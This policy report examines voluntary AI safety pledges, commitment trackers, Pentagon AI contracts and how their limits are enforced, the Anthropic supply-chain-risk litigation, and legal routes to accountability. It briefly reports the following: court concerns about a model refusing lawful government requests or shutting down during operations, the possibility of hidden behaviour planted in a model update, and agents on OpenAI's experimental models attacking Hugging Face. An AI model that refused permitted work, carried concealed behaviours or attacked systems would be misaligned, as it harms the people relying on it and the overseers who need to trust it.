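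In the more recent *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that voluntary promises have this weakness. He hopes that careful companies can lead others to improve by example, because recruits and customers reward good practices, but he also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would limit the pace of development. This fits the reason Anthropic gave for its rewrite, since a law that applied to every developer would remove the fear of stopping alone. He adds that if the company ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That verb is firmer than any in the framework's list of goals, but it appears in a personal essay, and the company would be the only judge of whether the condition had been met.

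## Checking a promise against the record with commitment trackers

A reader who has graded every verb in a promise must still compare the promise with what the company did to know whether it was kept. Several groups publish these comparisons as records or scorecards called commitment trackers. Most trackers cover public promises that many companies have made in the same words, and three sets of pledges to governments fit that description best.

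### The pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

The Biden White House announced the oldest set of commitments in July 2023, with seven signatories. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The usual verb is "commit". Sometimes a definite act follows it, such as setting up bounties for outsiders who report weaknesses, and sometimes a goal as vague as "advancing privacy". As Wang and colleagues describe the text, the companies "intend" to follow the commitments until regulations cover the same issues.

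Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They "undertake" to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. That is the firmest language in the three sets, but each company sets its own thresholds.

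The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 relies on the word "should". The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time. The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) uses that name and calls the accord "in many ways a positive step".

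Copying the wording from the signed pages that Trump posted can also help a tracker avoid errors in news reports. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a promise to ensure that models don't access technical systems "in intended ways". This is presumably a slip for "unintended", the word in Mascellino's account, but a tracker that copied Duball's wording would record nearly the opposite of the promise.

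| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main verbs | "Commit", "intend" | "Undertake", "will", "commit not to" | "Should" |
| A promise that is easy to check | Set up bounties for reporting weaknesses | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Have an outside auditor or evaluator |
| A promise that is hard to check | Empower trust and safety teams | Withhold a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds | Fix the problems that auditors identify |

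### The Accord's deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published five after its AI task force met with the companies. The deadlines in the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the table also lists what each one leaves unspecified.

| Deadline | Each company's commitment | What it leaves open |
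|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing team counts |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit has to finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How distant the dates on the timeline can be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the minimum is |
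| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

These are much easier to check than the September text, since "hire an external auditor by December 31" has an act and a date. The last one is weaker because it uses the word "aim", so a company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would still have kept its promise.

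Missing a deadline has few consequences because the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan reports. A late company can expect bad publicity, and perhaps some irritation from an administration that is also a large customer, but only if someone notices the delay.

### Scoring sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues have done the most thorough check on any of these pledges. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, using the pledge's own words, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

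With 16 companies, that made 480 scores, each one or zero. Two authors scored every case separately, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The authors call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Roughly half the final scores were ones, and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments.

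The scores are based only on what the companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024, not on leaks or news reports. A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, though the company may have kept the promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (76.7 percent) and Microsoft (73.3 percent). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 percent. Apple was last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average is 54 percent in Wang and colleagues' abstract, 53.3 percent in their results and 52 percent in the version of the abstract on the journal's website. The company scores they list average 52.5 percent, so "just over half" is a safe description.

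The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper again has two averages, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The higher one can't be right, because no company met all three indicators, and even if each of the other five companies had met two, the average would be about 21 percent. The next lowest score was 34.4 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is more surprising because a company has good reason to publicize these rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

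Companies scored highest, at 92.2 percent, on marking AI-generated audio and images. Much of that score came from the half of the companies that didn't make audio or image models but got the points anyway. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 46 percent.

The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The forum may help its members keep their promises, or large companies may have more staff to write about what they do. A score based on disclosures can't separate these explanations. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review used a different method and reached broadly similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, it asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on testing models and watermarking than on sharing information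 and reporting.

### METR, the Midas Project and the AI Safety Index

The Wang study is a snapshot of 2024. Other groups update their records, although they measure different things.

METR's index of safety frameworks mainly records which companies have published one. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies. All were Seoul signatories, so 60 percent of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR has also compared what the policies contain, but it doesn't grade the companies.

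The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, launched its Seoul tracker when the Paris deadline arrived. It checks whether each signatory published a framework and grades how well the text meets the Seoul commitments. Grading the text made a difference for xAI, which published a framework in time for the summit but called it a draft and applied it only to future models. xAI planned to publish a revised version within three months, and the Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that it had missed that date. The final version came out in August. xAI met the Seoul deadline if publication was the only test, but a reader who expected a policy covering its current models would have marked it six months late.

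The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers much more than promises. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people.

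Those grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework, the Pentagon agreements of 2026 and the Accord, so they are poor evidence of where the companies stand now. They also depend on the experts' standards. The D grades might seem unfair to someone who thinks no company can yet plan for controlling superhuman AI, but generous to someone who thinks companies shouldn't build it without a plan.

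A score can measure publication, the quality of a text or a company's conduct. If a developer publishes an excellent framework that requires tests before every release, then releases a model without testing it, it would score well on the first two despite breaking its promise. Most readers care about conduct, though it is the hardest of the three to see from outside. The Wang study is about conduct, but it measures what companies disclosed about it.

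These records can be useful even when imperfect. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. The study, based on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

### Counting the promises nobody can check

Suppose a company has made ten promises. It has kept six and broken one, and nobody outside can check the other three. If the tracker counts unknowns as failures, the company scores 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. If the tracker leaves them out, it scores 6 out of 7, or 86 percent. Both figures are correct, and the company will probably use the higher one in a press release.

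The true figure is between 60 percent, if the company broke all three promises with unknown outcomes, and 90 percent, if it kept them. Leaving those three out means assuming that the company kept them at the same rate as the others. That assumption is generous, because companies are more likely to publicize what they have done well.

Leaving unknowns out of the score also rewards secrecy. A company that openly broke four promises and kept six would score 60 percent, but by concealing three of the failures it could raise its score to 86 percent. Counting unknowns as failures, as Wang and colleagues did, removes any gain from concealment. That is a good argument for the stricter method, but it also penalizes a company for keeping quiet about its defenses against theft, where silence may be sensible. The best solution is to publish the three counts ("six kept, one broken, three unknown") and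 let readers calculate the score themselves.

A percentage also gives every promise the same weight. A company that publishes nine reports on time and releases one dangerous model in breach of its framework would score 90 percent.

### Turning an Accord pledge into an entry

Before a promise's deadline passes, the people running a tracker need to decide what would count as keeping it, because it is easy to adjust the test once the result is known. An entry should state who must do what, by what date, and what evidence would show that they did it. The next table does this for the auditor pledge, with OpenAI as the example.

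| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI |
| Act | Sign an agreement for an outside body to assess whether its controls on frontier models work |
| Date | December 31, 2026 |
| Evidence | A public statement that names the auditor and describes the work, confirmed by the auditor |
| Situation before the pledge | Any outside assessments that OpenAI had already arranged |
| Mark as kept | The evidence shows an agreement signed by the date |
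| Mark as broken | OpenAI admits that it has no such agreement, or documents show that it signed late |
| Mark as unknown | OpenAI says it has an auditor but won't identify it |

The act in this entry involves a judgment, because the White House's December deadline mentions only hiring an auditor. The requirement that the auditor assess whether the controls work comes from the September text. This requirement matters for a company like Anthropic, because the yearly outside review under its framework covers only procedures and wouldn't be enough for this entry. Anthropic could reasonably object that the December deadline doesn't include that requirement, and a fair tracker would print the objection.

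The tracker's row on the situation before the pledge helps show whether the pledge changed anything. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices the accord recommends. A tracker can therefore accurately rate a company as fully compliant even if the company has changed nothing since signing.

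Identifying the actor also takes care. Musk signed for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX, which now owns it. Since the September text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, might argue that some of the terms barely apply to it. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in 2023, when companies that mostly didn't develop models promised to protect model weights. They recommend tailoring each promise to what the company does, and suggest that companies report their actions six months after signing, which for the Accord would be the end of March 2027.

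### Disputed verdicts and vague promises

Even a careful tracker entry can be disputed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them, and it had earlier described the March release as experimental. The Seoul text requires "public transparency" but sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. A reader who thinks transparency has to be prompt will side with the parliamentarians, while one who sticks to the words will probably side with Google. A tracker could avoid some of this disagreement by recording the delay, which nobody disputes, separately from the verdict.

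Other disputes arise when a company does one thing that fits a promise and another that seems to contradict it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. To treat every company alike, they credited constructive steps regardless of contrary conduct. The same sentence of the pledge also promises to advance privacy, which encryption does, and a company that has promised both can justify almost any balance between them.

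Trackers rarely mark vague promises as "broken" because nobody can say what would break them. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering trust and safety teams, but the other fourteen companies hadn't demonstrably broken the promise. If one of them dissolved its team, it could say that it had spread the work across the company. A company can also show that it "advances AI safety research" by publishing one paper, however little it spends on it.

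A promise that includes a number can still be hard to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The allegation is serious, but a strict tracker would have to mark the promise as unknown, with a note about Fortune's report, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and OpenAI hasn't published the total needed to calculate the 20 percent.

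A company can also change a promise before anyone tests it. Trackers should therefore save the original text and record any later version as a separate entry.

### Why trackers rarely cover defense contracts

None of the 30 indicators in the Wang study concerns what a military customer does with a model. Palantir signed the 2023 commitments and supplies the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, but its score of 36.7 percent reflects practices such as public reporting and bounties. The indicators leave out military use because the pledges are about how companies develop and release models.

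Promises in defense contracts would be hard for a tracker to find because so much of the text is secret. Some civilian rules have the same problem. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* on a White House meeting with the leading AI companies about regulating frontier models. The government was not making the terms public.

Evidence of conduct is even scarcer because the relevant use happens on classified networks. An outsider can't check whether OpenAI's cleared staff are "in the loop" or whether an analyst has asked the company's model about Americans at a rally. If a tracker listed ten promises from such an agreement, it might confirm one and mark nine as unknown. The company would score 10 percent if unknowns counted as failures or 100 percent if they were excluded, and neither figure would be worth publishing.

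Journalists sometimes fill the gap, as they did when they exposed the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud. Wang and colleagues relied only on companies' own disclosures. A tracker that did the same would have missed that violation until Microsoft announced its response. For defense work, it makes more sense to accept leaked documents, court records and news reports as evidence, and to note how reliable each one is. A tracker could also list the promises it can't check and the document that would settle each one. For OpenAI's oversight promise, that would be the redacted "System Oversight" section of its February 27 amendment.

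## Asking who can enforce a limit in a government contract

Outsiders can rarely check how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network, so enforcing a limit on that use falls mainly to the company that signed the contract. The earlier example, in which an analyst uses OpenAI's model to trace phones from three antiwar rallies, shows how hard enforcement would be. The search probably breaches the March 2 surveillance language, if the parties signed it.

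### Following the breach

First, somebody has to notice. The people at the rallies won't, because nobody tells them about the search. The analyst and the supervisor know about it but think it is legal. OpenAI might find out if one of its classifiers flags the request and someone with a security clearance reads the alert. Otherwise the search may stay hidden until an inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, happens to review the program.

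Then somebody with rights under the contract has to complain. OpenAI can do this if it holds the contract. If the Pentagon got the model through an integrator such as Palantir, OpenAI's contract is with the integrator, which would have to decide whether to confront the Pentagon, a major customer, on OpenAI's behalf.

What happens next depends on the type of contract. Tillipman explains that disputes under an ordinary federal contract go through the Contract Disputes Act. The vendor submits a claim to the contracting officer, the government official who manages the contract. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or name a date for the decision. A vendor that loses can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The vendor usually has to keep performing during the dispute, so the analyst can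 keep using the model, and a final ruling may come years after the search.

The vendor's remedy under the Act is usually money, which works much better for an unpaid bill than for this kind of breach. The Pentagon paid for the analyst's requests as it would for any others, so OpenAI hasn't lost any revenue. OpenAI could claim that the search damaged its reputation, but it would struggle to put a figure on the damage, especially if the search is still secret.

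The Act does not cover other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used for its prototype AI deals. Tillipman notes that the parties may copy the Act's procedures into their agreement but are not required to.

| Step | Ordinary federal contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The company that holds the contract | The same |
| Who decides | The contracting officer, then a board or court | Whoever the agreement names |
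| Whether the vendor has to keep working | Usually yes | Depends on the agreement |
| How long it takes | Months or years | Depends on the agreement |
| What the vendor can win | Usually money | The remedies the parties negotiated |

A vendor with bargaining power could use this freedom to negotiate a right to suspend the service within a day of a breach, or an arbitrator with a security clearance. But a vendor in a hurry could end up with almost no way to enforce its limits. OpenAI negotiated its classified deal in a few days and hasn't published the dispute terms.

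### Why the people at the rally can't use the contract

The people whose phones the analyst tracked have the best reason to complain, but they didn't sign the contract. A court lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that person a right to do so, and with government contracts it usually assumes they didn't. A California county claimed that drug makers had charged its clinics more for medicines than the companies' agreements with the federal government allowed. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the county couldn't sue to enforce those agreements, even though they existed to protect buyers like its clinics. A protester would have a weaker case, since the Pentagon's AI contracts exist to equip the military.

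The protesters could instead sue the government for violating the Fourth Amendment. But they would have to show that the government had searched their data, and the evidence is probably classified. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was intercepting their calls.

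### Termination comes after the harm

The government can normally end a contract "for convenience", meaning without showing that the vendor did anything wrong. It pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the vendor expected on the rest. An ordinary federal contract doesn't give the vendor the same right. A vendor that complains therefore risks losing the contract.

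OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Tillipman objects that termination only withdraws the technology, after the prohibited use has already happened. The rally search takes minutes, so even if OpenAI could leave on a day's notice, the command would still have the protesters' home addresses.

A vendor's threat to terminate the contract might still deter a breach if the Pentagon depended on the model. But that dependence would also give the government a reason to stop the vendor from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied heavily on Claude during the Iran war. Because of that reliance, the Post reported, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

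That dependence seems to have declined since then. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) still considered it unclear in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, though the news reports they cite about the Pentagon's difficulties removing Claude date from March. A vendor can still leave once a substitute exists, but threatening to do so gives it little leverage.

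### Enforcing a limit with software

A filter could block the rally search before it ran. Tillipman therefore thinks OpenAI's safety stack, over which the company claims full discretion, may on paper be the most meaningful protection in its agreement.

How much this protects anyone depends on what OpenAI can see. Evidence from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, described below, suggests that a vendor may see very little. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government version of Claude included a monitor that scored each prompt for risk. But Anthropic couldn't read the scores or the prompts, and the monitor couldn't block anything. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't change it or shut it off. Judge Rita Lin therefore called the company's usage restrictions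 "a purely contractual limit".

OpenAI describes a much stronger arrangement, and it may well have one. To assess it, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI's cleared staff read the prompts or only scores and summaries, whether they can block a request or only report it, and whom they may tell. Someone who sees the rally search on a classified network can't describe it to a reporter, or even to an OpenAI lawyer who lacks the right clearance. They could probably tell the contracting officer or the inspector general, both of whom work for the department that ran the search.

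Altman's remarks to staff in early March suggest that their role is mostly technical. Tillipman quotes him as telling an all-hands meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but didn't want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. On this account, a cleared engineer could warn that the model often misidentifies trucks, but not that a strike is unwise. The remark doesn't rule out reporting a breach of contract, which is different from objecting to a strike. But staff who are told that operations aren't their business may be slower to report a breach.

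The published terms don't settle which clause prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. Tillipman thinks the Hegseth memo indicates the Pentagon's answer, because its demand about usage policies can cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That depends on the government's tolerance, which could end when a competitor offers an equally good model with fewer filters. If the contract protects the safety stack as firmly as OpenAI says, that tolerance matters less until the contract comes up for renewal.

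### The two designations

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen to a company that insists on a limit. After Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government acted against the company in several ways within a week.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even for unrelated work. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252). He made a second designation the same day under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), according to a court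 order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In a four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also complained that the company was "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the military's use of Claude.

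Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It challenged the designation under the 2018 Act in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). It challenged everything else in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where Lin heard the case.

### What Judge Lin decided

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

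The judge held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The posts and Michael's memo contained repeated complaints about the company's rhetoric, and the punishment extended far beyond military systems. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before acting. She decided that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage and doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth also hadn't followed the required procedures. The government conceded that no law authorized his order to contractors.

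Lin found the Pentagon's explanation implausible because Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, and the government's lawyers stopped arguing that it could. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

The government's better argument was about future models. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Justice Department lawyers as saying that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A hostile supplier could therefore hide something in an update. Lin answered that this is true of every supplier's models, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Her second point is weaker than her first because a test can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

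Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that hadn't taken final action. Lin's ruling limits how the government can punish a company for insisting on Anthropic's two exceptions. It doesn't give Anthropic a right to sell Claude with them, because Lin confirmed that the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

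The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during a war.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the 2018 Act covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes their reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government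 users asked. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off doesn't fully answer this worry, because a model trained to refuse can do so without any action by the company. But one refusal problem in the record before her involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

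The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, siding with Anthropic. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is presumably a slip for "did not", since the argument as written would count against Anthropic.

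| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, the Section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 Act |
| Was Anthropic a covered risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No | Yes |
| Result | The court blocked all three | The exclusion stands |

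Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes and different government actions. Lin also ruled on a boycott and a government-wide ban, which are much harder to explain as a dispute about contract terms. But the two courts clearly disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere or make civilian agencies drop it.

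### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision. Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe the threats the law addresses differently. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

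The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear this one and still agree with the panel.

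*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, and accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Anthropic's lawyer likewise conceded to the judges in May that the government could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The two sides therefore agree that either party can decline to do business with the other, but disagree about what else the government may do.

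### What the cases mean for other vendors

Insisting on the two exceptions was expensive. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose at least half its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The March injunction prevented much of the damage, and the government pointed to the company's growing revenue as evidence that it hadn't suffered. Even so, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

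Neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon had broken a usage limit. Anthropic's limits had been in force for about two years, during which the company received a top-secret facility clearance and, by its account, only praise for Claude's performance. The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted the limits removed. The cases are therefore better evidence of what happens to a company that refuses to give up a limit than of what happens to one that enforces it.

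But the record does include something close to a first attempt at enforcement, when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop the use. Michael still counted the question against Anthropic in the memo. An AI company that sees little of its model's classified use can often detect a breach only by asking, so holding such questions against it could discourage the first step of enforcement.

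The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also discourage technical enforcement. A company that blocks a lawful request with a filter is doing roughly what worried the majority. OpenAI is in a better position than Anthropic was, because it says the Pentagon agreed to its safety stack. Still, if the Pentagon decided the stack endangered operations, it could cite the September decision.

The lawsuits also show how quickly courts can act. Anthropic got its injunction 17 days after suing, but Lin's final ruling took more than five months and the D.C. Circuit's took more than six, even on an accelerated schedule. A dispute over a secret search would probably take longer, since the evidence in these cases was unusually accessible because the government had announced its actions on social media.

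### Limits set by statute

Congress could put the limits in a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used. No vendor could then win a contract by offering to waive them. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and lethal targeting, because procurement rules were never meant to do so.

The annual defense bill is the main way for Congress to pass limits on military AI. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any, though advocates saw growing interest. The Senate committee has since approved its draft rules on autonomous weapons, but Congress was still considering the wider bill in mid-November. The separate bills on buying location data haven't become law either.

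The table compares these proposals with others that Axios described.

| Proposal | What it would fix | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a weapon, and records of its targets (Senate draft) | Some control during an attack, and evidence afterward | "Ultimate human responsibility", the draft's general standard, is vague |
| Warrant for buying location data (separate bills) | The legal gap behind the rally search | Slower intelligence work |
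| A "five-second rule" for AI weapons (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Approvals too fast for any thought | Too slow for some defenses, too short for real review |
| Congressional verification before a contract award (the same group) | Reliance on the vendor's and the Pentagon's own assurances | Delay, and limited technical expertise in Congress |
| More openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon (Future of Life Institute) | Secret terms | Classified details |

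The five-second rule is the easiest of these to check, but it would stop only the very fastest approvals. The hypothetical officers with 48 seconds per target would comply, and so would the operators who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's proposals. Yet five seconds could be too long for a ship defending itself against a missile, so the rule would need an exception for such cases, and Congress would have to keep that exception from covering ordinary attacks.

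Hegseth's memo emphasizes speed, so the Pentagon would probably object that fixed rules slow it down. Congress can also take years to amend a statute that turns out badly. These are good reasons to leave testing methods to regulations, but weaker reasons to leave open whether the military may track Americans at a rally, because the answer doesn't depend on which model the analyst uses.

A statute also needs someone to enforce it. The protesters would still struggle to prove that the government had searched their data, and a vendor would have no claim unless its contract repeated the rule. Congress, unlike a vendor, can refuse to fund a forbidden use, require inspectors general to audit the logs, and let people sue once an audit shows that the government searched their data. It could also redefine supply chain risk to exclude a company's openly stated contract terms, which would make it safer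 for a vendor to hold the Pentagon to a limit.

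## Asking who can hold a company to a public promise

A company's blog post or safety framework has no second signatory who could enforce it, but laws partly make up for this. Some penalize companies for misleading consumers or investors, and a few newer ones require AI developers to follow their own safety plans.

California is testing in court whether a state can hold an AI company to its public promises. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

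The table lists the main legal routes. Its last column gives the kind of wording that makes each claim harder to win.

| Route | Who can act | What they have to prove | What the company faces | Wording that helps the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order, then fines for breaking it | Vague praise, prominent conditions |
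| State consumer law | Attorneys general, often consumers too | Much the same, with differences between states | Penalties per violation, court orders | The same |
| Securities law | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | An important false or misleading statement to investors | Damages, penalties | Vague praise, specific warnings |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general only | A breach of the Act or of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | "May", "goal", "where appropriate" |
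| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The attorney general | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of duties in the Act | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little, because the duties don't depend on a promise |
| Charity law | State attorneys general | Misuse of charitable assets, or breach of an agreement | Court orders | Depends on the agreement |

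### Deceptive promises to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* notes that claims about what an AI system can do have to meet the same standard as claims about any other product.

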